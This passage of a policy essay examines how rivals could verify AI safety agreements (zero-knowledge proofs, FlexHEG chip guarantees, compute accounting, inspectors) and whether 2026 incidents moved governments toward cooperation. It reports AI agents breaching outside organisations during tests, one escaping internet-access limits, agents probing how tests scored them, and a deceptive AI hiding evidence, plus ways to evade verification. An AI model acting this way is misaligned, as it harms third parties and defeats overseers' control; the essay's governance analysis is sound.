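Rivals may also want to keep their AI systems secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. In a well-known example, you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to you, your chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million, so after twenty correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Similarly, a developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its system and prove that whatever matches the fingerprint meets the specification.

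*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay by Ammann and Dalrymple for the American think tank IFP, calls zero-knowledge proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI. The expense depends on how much computation the proof has to cover. Proving that a frontier model produced a certain answer means covering all the computation behind that answer. Checking a certificate for a small controller takes far less computation, so zero-knowledge proofs may become practical there first. They could hide the controller but not the world model, because rivals have to read the world model to judge whether it is realistic.

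A valid certificate still leaves the most important questions open. Ammann points out in her revised thesis that the other party needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. Ammann and Dalrymple describe the same problem with safety tests, where outsiders can't be confident that the developer submitted the right model or left it unchanged afterwards. The American controller's certificate also can't rule out a powerful ungated AI elsewhere in the United States.

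To rule out secret jobs, rivals need to know what all the relevant computers are doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called compute accounting. The owner of a data centre lists every job its chips have run and shows that these jobs used all of the chips' computing capacity, leaving none for a secret job.

The accounts have to be precise. In a month, 10,000 H100 chips can perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the owner can't explain 5% of that, the gap is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit on new training runs in MIRI's draft treaty. Under Aguirre's much higher cap, the same monthly gap would matter much less, since hiding one forbidden run would take 32 years.

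### How the chips could produce the evidence

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a plan to make AI chips produce these accounts themselves. Dalrymple came up with the plan, and in 2025 ARIA published three reports it had commissioned on the subject. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argues that governments can impose safety rules only if they can assure one another that no credible effort could flout them.

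On the podcast, Dalrymple compared AI chips with nuclear material. Uranium is easier to trace than computation, which leaves no distinctive physical signature. But a chip, unlike uranium, can run a program that controls what else it runs.

A FlexHEG device would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". In the strongest design, all data and instructions pass through this processor on their way in or out.
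2. The guarantee processor records what the chip computes and signs the record with a secret key stored inside the enclosure. The owner can then show a rival a short signed claim, such as "this model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train", and keep the details private.
3. Sensors detect any attempt to break in, for example by measuring the electrical properties of a fine mesh in the walls. The device then wipes its key, so it can no longer sign anything. It can also destroy the chip by burning out microscopic fuses.
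4. If the parties want enforcement as well as evidence, the guarantee processor blocks whatever breaks the rules. Dalrymple's example is a rule that developers must test a large model for dangerous abilities after every 10²⁰ FLOP of training and pause if it fails.
5. The device needs a new update or licence every few months. Without one, the guarantee processor stops the chip.

The most useful rule for gatekeeping would prevent a dangerous model from running without its gatekeeper. The devices could encrypt the model's parameters so that only other approved devices could run it, and only with agreed safeguards. If the gatekeeper were one of those safeguards, rivals would know that the certified system was in use.

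Keeping the record is difficult because thousands of chips train a model together and pass results back and forth, so the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, although the two chips had done only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, solve this by having each chip keep a separate count for every other chip whose work could have contributed to its own. For a million chips, the log takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

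A developer could also cheat by disguising the results of one training run as data for the next. Petrie and Aarne would let outside data in only after an audit or a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a delay of three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP over successive runs.

Rivals would also have to agree on who can change the rules. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, a device accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. If three out of five governments are enough, three allies can rewrite the rules for the other two. If all five must sign, any one can block a change, including one that fixes a security flaw. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others, such as a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a number within an agreed range. The parties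 could guarantee a minimum level of use that no later vote could remove, so that no country had to fear foreigners switching off its computers. But if someone found a security flaw in the part of the system that guarantees this minimum, nobody could repair it without the chip owners' help.

Dalrymple originally wanted the devices to do all this without anyone knowing where they were or what they were computing. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can't detect intentions, and searching a program for flaws takes the same computation whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Nobody could trust a new device without inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations.

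Petrie and colleagues also estimate when an agreement based on these devices would be stable. If others noticed cheating soon enough to hold the cheat's chance of winning to 75%, the agreement would last as long as the parties saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development and thought winning was at most about 1.5 times as good as the agreement. By a rough calculation, a cheat who wins 75% of the time, survives 90% of the time and values winning at 1.5 can expect about 1.01 if losing is worth nothing, which is roughly equal to the value of 1 from keeping the agreement. In Dalrymple's game, both sides gating is also worth about two thirds of winning, but cooperation needs a 34% risk. Most of the difference comes from detection, because a cheat who goes unnoticed wins almost every time.

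### What people have built so far

On the podcast in January 2025, Dalrymple said he thought about 20 very skilled engineers could put the system together in 12 to 18 months, which is 20 to 30 person-years. Three months later, Petrie and Aarne's estimates for four component projects added up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Their plan was also less ambitious, since its enclosure would show that someone had broken in but wouldn't have to disable the chip. They expected a major effort to cost $10m to $100m.

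The only FlexHEG prototype they mention measures a chip's power use in fine detail. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still described the devices as "conceptual" and recommended working in parallel on simpler mechanisms, such as chips that need a periodic licence or can only be networked with a fixed set of other chips. As of October 2026, no complete system appears to be public.

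Some of the technology needed for such checks exists. By April 2025, Nvidia had released an early version of a feature that encrypts work on its chips and confirms which software they are running. It covered only a single server, and Nvidia didn't claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were using such features to produce signed records of how developers had trained their models. IBM and Private Machines sell enclosures with the highest rating under the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken the current ones, although an older IBM device was broken. AI chips are harder to enclose securely because they can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each, and cooling them requires either very thin walls or openings for air or liquid, which an attacker could use.

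Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break even the best enclosures available now. Dalrymple said on the podcast that the problem is open, and that a year or two of failed attempts might convince him it can't be solved. A device that reveals tampering but can't prevent it would still be useful if inspectors visited regularly, because a cheat would have to open thousands of devices without leaving a trace.

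The devices would also take years to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build them into all leading chips, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work. If manufacturers started now, the changeover would finish between 2030 and 2034. A replacement network card for existing machines might be ready within two to four years of starting the project. Dalrymple thought the critical period would last only six or seven years, so the built-in version could come too late.

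Rivals also have to trust the people who make the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and a device using both would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. The duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% of a chip's price to 10%, which is affordable if the alternative is no agreement.

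They also propose taking one device in every thousand off the production line for detailed tests. If a manufacturer had tampered with ten devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1%. With 1,000 it would be 63%, and with 5,000 over 99%. Training a frontier model in secret takes thousands of chips, so random tests would probably catch a manufacturer preparing for it. But a single compromised device might be enough to copy out a finished model.

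### Inspectors and registers

Until such hardware exists, an agreement would have to rely on people and simpler equipment. In MIRI's draft, inspectors monitor declared data centres continuously, and if they can't verify what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. Scher and colleagues compare this to the American rule that meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Inspectors can easily confirm that chips are off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the owner could stack them on a table, without the racks, cooling and network cables they need to work.

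Inspectors could ask operators to keep a register of the jobs their chips run. A register that lists only the type and size of each job is easy to fake, because an operator can record one large training run as several small ones. If the register also included everything needed to repeat each run, such as the data and saved copies of the model, inspectors could check it properly, but they would also learn the developer's methods.

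Other evidence can make it riskier to submit a false register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests measuring power use to distinguish training from running a finished model, putting cameras in data centres, and checking building plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Companies that supply data centres may also know of undeclared sites.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | When it could be ready |
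|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off under supervision | Those chips are doing nothing | Gives up all their useful work | Now |
| Simple register of jobs | What the owner claims to be running | The owner can split up or mislabel jobs | Now |
| Signed records from existing chips | Which software ran, and on what data | Physical attacks by the owner | Early versions existed in 2025 |
| Seals and cameras around existing chips | Whether someone has opened a machine | Someone may know how to defeat the seal | One to three years from the start of the work |
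| FlexHEG devices in all frontier chips | What the chips did, without the details | A state may break the enclosure | About four to eight years from the start of the work |

Universal gatekeeping would still be harder to inspect than a halt. Rivals could make inspection easier by keeping their most dangerous models in a few declared data centres, with inspectors from every party present, and limiting all other chips to weaker AI. This would be intrusive, but it wouldn't require new hardware and would suit Dalrymple's sealed container.

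### Weaknesses that would shorten the wait

A weakness that takes several years to matter shortens the time rivals have to build their defences, but it doesn't make the gatekeepers worthless.

Existing chips don't have guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a guarantee processor, the share of computing power without one would fall to a sixteenth in 40 months. But the old chips would be no less powerful, so if an AI from a few years earlier were already dangerous, their owners could still train it. Inspectors would have to seal the old chips, fit them with new network cards or buy them up.

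A country that makes its own chips could also leave the agreement by making chips without the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues accept that nothing can prevent this permanently. Inspectors would probably detect it in advance, because chip factories are few and hard to hide, and Dalrymple doubted that anyone could build a separate supply chain within five to ten years. That would give the other parties time to respond.

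Hidden clusters become more dangerous as training takes less compute. A thousand hidden H100s would take about three years at half speed to train a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, then after a little over four years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in less than two weeks.

Dalrymple expects that trend to stop soon. On the podcast, he estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP during childhood. He thinks evolution was free to search for good learning algorithms, so people are unlikely to find any that are more than about a hundred times as efficient as the brain's. This is speculative, since estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain. His figures are also less reassuring than he suggests. An algorithm a hundred times as efficient as the brain's would need 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest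 cluster that MIRI's draft leaves uninspected, could supply that in ten weeks to two years. If he is right about the limit and such a model is dangerous, reductions in the compute needed for training would eventually end the protection.

### Weaknesses that would defeat the gatekeeper

One stolen copy of a dangerous model could immediately defeat universal gatekeeping. A thief who got the parameters out of the protected hardware could run them on ordinary chips, and would need far fewer chips than it took to train the model. Encryption prevents this only if every device stays secure, and Aarne and Petrie accept that a thief may need to compromise only one. The standard for detecting secret training is much easier to meet, because a cheat has to avoid mistakes with thousands of devices. Rivals could reduce the danger by keeping the strongest models on very few machines under constant guard.

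Openly published models cause the same problem without any theft, and they are only about four months behind the frontier. Dalrymple proposes publishing dangerous models in encrypted form. Anyone could run one privately and for free, and could adapt it to some extent, but only on FlexHEG chips and with safeguards that users can't remove. This might satisfy people who want to use a model at home, but not researchers who want to examine or change its parameters. It also does nothing about models that developers have already published without encryption.

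Small models would be a more serious problem. Dalrymple doubts that extra computing at the time of use could make an old model like Llama 2 catastrophically dangerous. For larger models, he suggests limiting how fast and how widely people can run them by issuing a fixed number of permits, like taxi licences, so that the world might have to deal with "50,000 geniuses" but not 10 billion. But if a model that runs on a laptop or phone could cause a catastrophe, as Omohundro fears, mechanisms in data-centre chips would not control it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly warns that methods focused on AI chips would fail if developers could train dangerous models across thousands of consumer devices. The world would then have to rely on whatever defences people had finished.

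Better inspection can't resolve disagreements about the specification, because two governments may both accept that a proof is valid and still dispute whether it proves the right thing. Some of these disputes are easy to settle. If one government wants the risk of harm below 1 in 10,000 and the other wants it below 1 in 100,000, they can adopt the stricter limit. But if one insists that an international body must be able to shut the system down, and the other regards a foreign off-switch as a threat to its sovereignty, no system can satisfy both. The research interests of Ammann's programme include bargaining methods that could combine such preferences, even when people reveal them only in part.

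These disputes matter least for power grids, because neither side needs to approve the other's rules for charging batteries. They matter most for the systems that rivals fear most. An AI that finds flaws in software protects one country and threatens another, so there may be no specification of "harm" that both would sign, and neither would want to show the other its world model of a cyber or military conflict. If governments exempted such systems from the gatekeeper on national defence grounds, the agreement would leave out the most dangerous AI. Banning a few of these systems completely might be easier, because governments wouldn't have to agree on what safe use would look like.

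## Whether visible danger makes rivals more willing to agree

Every inspection scheme in the previous section requires governments to be willing to let others inspect them. Ammann similarly writes in her revised thesis that a proof is useful only to the extent that the parties are prepared to act on it. Whether the charge against guaranteed-safe AI holds therefore depends partly on how rivals react when they see that AI is hard to control.

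One of two predictions is that evidence that alignment is hard will bring rivals together. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a LessWrong post, supports this prediction by arguing that people are much more reasonable about concrete concerns than abstract ones. In 2024, most demonstrations of AI risk were academic exercises in tricking models into misbehaving. By 2026, people could point to real cases, such as a model that Anthropic held back because attackers might use it to exploit weaknesses in software. Dalrymple's model also supports the prediction, because its players can cooperate once they believe that ungated AI is dangerous enough.

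The race prediction is that evidence of danger will appear in the middle of a race and change little, because the leader fears losing its lead and everyone else sees a chance to catch up. Rivals may also want the ability that causes the alarm, since a model that can break into computers worries its developer but interests an army. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a higher risk of a setback didn't clearly make people more careful.

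### What would tell the predictions apart

Speeches and summits are weak evidence that visible danger has made rivals more willing to agree. Frightened rivals would announce a dialogue, but so would rivals who wanted to look responsible while they carried on. Better evidence is what each side gives up, whether its promise also covers its competitors, and whether anyone else can check that the promise is kept.

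| After a visible incident | If danger brings rivals together | If the race carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Accept delays that could cost them their position | Stop briefly to fix the fault, then resume |
| Promises | Several rivals accept the same limits | Each acts alone or promises something vague |
| Governments | Limit their own AI and let others check | Discuss incidents and keep competing |
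| Chips | Offer access in return for inspections | Restrict sales to hold the other side back |
| A year later | The restraint is still there | The restraint has gone |

The incidents that alarmed people most came in July 2026, so only later events can show how rivals reacted to them. Two of the best-known pieces of evidence for the race prediction came before that. In February Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and in May Ammann published her judgement that consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

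### What the companies did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until late that month. Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access, and the company suspended other tool-use training and testing of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when confident in its extra safeguards. Reuters soon reported, citing the Wall Street Journal,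 that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

These pauses are evidence for the warning prediction, and the later one is stronger evidence. A two-week pause is only about an eighth of the frontier's four-month lead over open-weight models, so a company could accept it without believing that much was wrong. An open-ended pause and a cancelled release are a bigger sacrifice.

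But each company was reacting to faults in its own agents, and had good reason to do so even if no rival followed, since agents that break into other people's computers invite lawsuits and frighten customers. A pause also binds only the company that pauses, so Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories had no duty to stop. If the others carry on, the pause lowers the world's risk only while it lasts, and only by that company's share of the risk.

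More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. MIRI's draft agreement puts the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000, so the signatories could make up as much as a fifth of them, though some signatories probably do other jobs. Dalrymple thought that some decision-makers in the laboratories didn't know that their counterparts took the danger seriously, and the letter matters mainly because it helps rivals learn this about one another. Public statements help more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, though, and an endorsement doesn't commit a company to any particular delay.

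### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect in February 2026, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

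Supporters of the race prediction can fairly say that a company known for its concern about safety gave way to competition. But the change came five months before the July breaches, so it is not evidence of how Anthropic responded to them. Anthropic did pause some training in the summer, even though the new policy had weakened its promise.

The new policy also resembles how a cautious player should act in a stag hunt, holding back only if it is fairly sure its rival will too. A company that makes its restraint depend on what its competitors do might therefore be willing to join an agreement that covered them.

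If several companies adopt the same condition and the leading three are within weeks of one another, none of them has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three think their models are too dangerous. Only a promise that applies to all of them at once would solve this problem. The change also undermines Dalrymple's argument that gatekeepers have no downside compared with stopping, because that argument relied on the companies' promises to stop.

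### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the end of September 2026 that looks more like an agreement among rivals. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to use robust internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, set up teams for the purpose, work with independent outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. They later told the White House that they would have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026. They want the committee, which will judge whether they are keeping the accord, to meet by 31 January 2027.

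Unlike the pauses, the accord had direct competitors make the same promises on the same day. But it is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", so a company can drop it and face some embarrassment. It goes further than the published frameworks that state laws require in one respect, because outsiders will review the companies' controls. But the auditors will examine how a company manages its AI, and the announced terms don't require anyone to stop building a system that fails an audit.

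Trump didn't present the accord as a way to slow AI development. iDNES.cz reports that he rejects the fear of AI escaping human control and says nobody can slow its development. In October, he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States in the lead. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

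### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026. It took place during a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for AI incidents.

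ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official statements, which are almost identical. Each describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House calls the subject super intelligence and the Chinese government calls it AI, although the White House had said both sides agreed to use its term. Neither statement commits either country to any limits.

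The channel might still be useful in an emergency, and people have compared it with the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In the July breach, for example, an American company's agents attacked another company during a test, and it is unclear from the published wording whether Washington would have had to inform Beijing.

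The two governments also disagree about where any wider rules should come from. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports talks but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue was enough, its spokesman replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). A treaty with inspectors, like MIRI's, would require Washington to accept an international body and Beijing to accept one that started with two members.

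Bessent described the next stage on 10 November. He expects the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to discussing evidence of safety, but each would learn only how the other tests its models, not whether a particular model had passed.

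Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The two governments also still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. In *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Volný asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. A safety specification would have to settle that question before anyone could prove that a weapon met the specification.

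The Chinese account is also vaguer than Bessent's. In it, Xi calls on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and Volný reports that it mentions no specific limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024, before the breaches of 2026, that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The newer understanding covers more operations, if Bessent has described it accurately, but the earlier one shows that the two countries can make this kind of promise without a recent incident to alarm them.

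The US and China kept competing throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting produced no major breakthrough and that China had threatened countermeasures. A dispute over chips could easily interrupt the AI talks, since they run alongside the trade talks.

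The restrictions also affect verification. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the most advanced chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. The more of its own chips China makes, the more any scheme based on guarantee processors needs the Chinese government's active help.

### Whether anyone agreed to let others check

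The table lists what each step covers and what somebody outside could confirm.

| Step in 2026 | Who it covers | What they gave up | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses, August and September | The company that paused | Some training and, at OpenAI, a planned release | Mostly the company's own statements |
| White House accord, September | Six American companies | No system that they must stop building | Auditors and a committee will review internal controls |
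| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Two governments | Nothing so far | Nothing so far |
| Understanding on military AI, November | Two governments | Major operations launched by AI alone | Neither side has published a method |

None of the announced terms requires a formal proof, sets a numerical limit on the risk of harm, or lets one country inspect another. The auditors come closest to providing inspections, but the companies will hire them, and China has no reason to rely on their findings. The incidents may have made rivals more willing to talk, but they haven't yet produced any of the commitments that universal gatekeeping would need.

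### Danger as rivals see it

Rivals act on how hard they think alignment is, which may differ from how hard it really is. METR, which investigated the July breach, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scoring them. A pessimist will see AI that pursued a goal nobody had given it and attacked a stranger's computers on the way, while an optimist will see a weak sandbox and a badly designed test, both of which engineers can fix. Rivals can therefore disagree about how dangerous the next model will be even if they agree on the facts of the breach.

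Visible incidents may also be a poor measure of the actual danger. An AI that was deliberately deceiving its developers would try to leave no evidence, so alignment could be hardest when nothing seems wrong. A careless user or a criminal, on the other hand, could cause a frightening incident with an AI that does what it is told. So even if warnings make rivals more willing to agree, they won't necessarily agree when the danger is greatest.

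Invented figures can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose that alignment has a 50% chance of being hard, that rivals reach an agreement in 30% of cases after a visible warning and in 5% without one, and that warnings appear 60% of the time if alignment is hard and 30% of the time if it is easy. The chance that alignment is hard and rivals agree is then 10%, only slightly above the 8% it would be if the two were independent and the overall chance of agreement were the same. If warnings appeared whenever alignment was hard and never when it was easy, the chance would be 15%.

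It also matters whose AI people fear. A developer who fears that its own system will escape has a reason to slow down, while a government that fears its rival's system has a reason to hurry. In the AsiaOne report, Bessent says that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this kind of fear counts as enmity, and more enmity makes a disaster more likely. A cyberattack by a Chinese model could therefore make American officials more worried about AI but less willing to hold back.

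Trump doesn't seem very worried about losing control of American systems. At the summit of Pacific Rim economies in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people must manage carefully, and said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" and wouldn't allow it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Someone with that view is unlikely to put the risk from ungated AI above the level of about 34% at which cooperation becomes stable in Dalrymple's model. The staff who signed the open letter, who don't negotiate treaties, may well put it higher.

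Public pressure could push a government further than its own beliefs would. *Have we already lost?* says that American voters are very sceptical of AI and that many in both parties want to slow it down, but mostly because of jobs and electricity use. Such voters might support a halt to new data centres, which would slow the race. They would have less reason to care whether a grid controller came with a safety proof. A commenter on the post warns that policies to please them could make the larger risks harder to deal with.

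### How much four months can show

The warning prediction has done fairly well among companies. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some training after the breaches, and both supported a public call about the pace of development. The race prediction has done better among governments. Washington agreed to talk, but it tightened its chip restrictions and refused to slow down. Guaranteed-safe AI needs governments as well as companies, so on the whole the record since July favours the race prediction.

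The lead is modest, because governments are slow to reach agreements. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a much more frightening warning than anything AI has produced. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline about eight months later, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't open for signature until 1968. By comparison, the United States and China announced their AI channel about ten weeks after the July breach.

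The test ban also shows that disputes over inspections can hold back rivals who are willing to agree. Negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958, so they had a draft to return to after the crisis, but they still couldn't settle on inspections. Largely for that reason, they left out underground tests and banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. AI training is more like an underground test, because a rival can't easily detect it from abroad. So even a crisis that frightened both governments might produce only a partial agreement if inspection methods weren't ready.

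The lack of a treaty so far proves little, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that, if danger brings rivals together, the chance of a binding agreement with inspections is 5% within four months of an incident, 25% within a year and 60% within three years. If the race carries on regardless, suppose the chances are 1%, 3% and 10%. Someone who started with even odds on the two predictions and saw no agreement would still give the first a 49% chance after four months, 44% after a year and 31% after three years.

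Governments' actions are stronger evidence than their inaction so far, but they also need careful interpretation. The United States had been restricting chip sales to China for years before July 2026, and Trump's dislike of international rules isn't new. Both may show that the breaches failed to change an old policy, which would match the race prediction, but neither shows that the danger made rivals less cooperative.

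The next few months will provide some better tests. UDN reports that the next round of the US–China dialogue was set for 27 November, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, although Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The companies' auditors should be at work by the end of the year. A new joint statement on human control would be weak evidence, because both predictions allow for one. It would be stronger evidence if either government told the other about an incident that embarrassed it, or let the other's experts repeat a safety test on one of its models.
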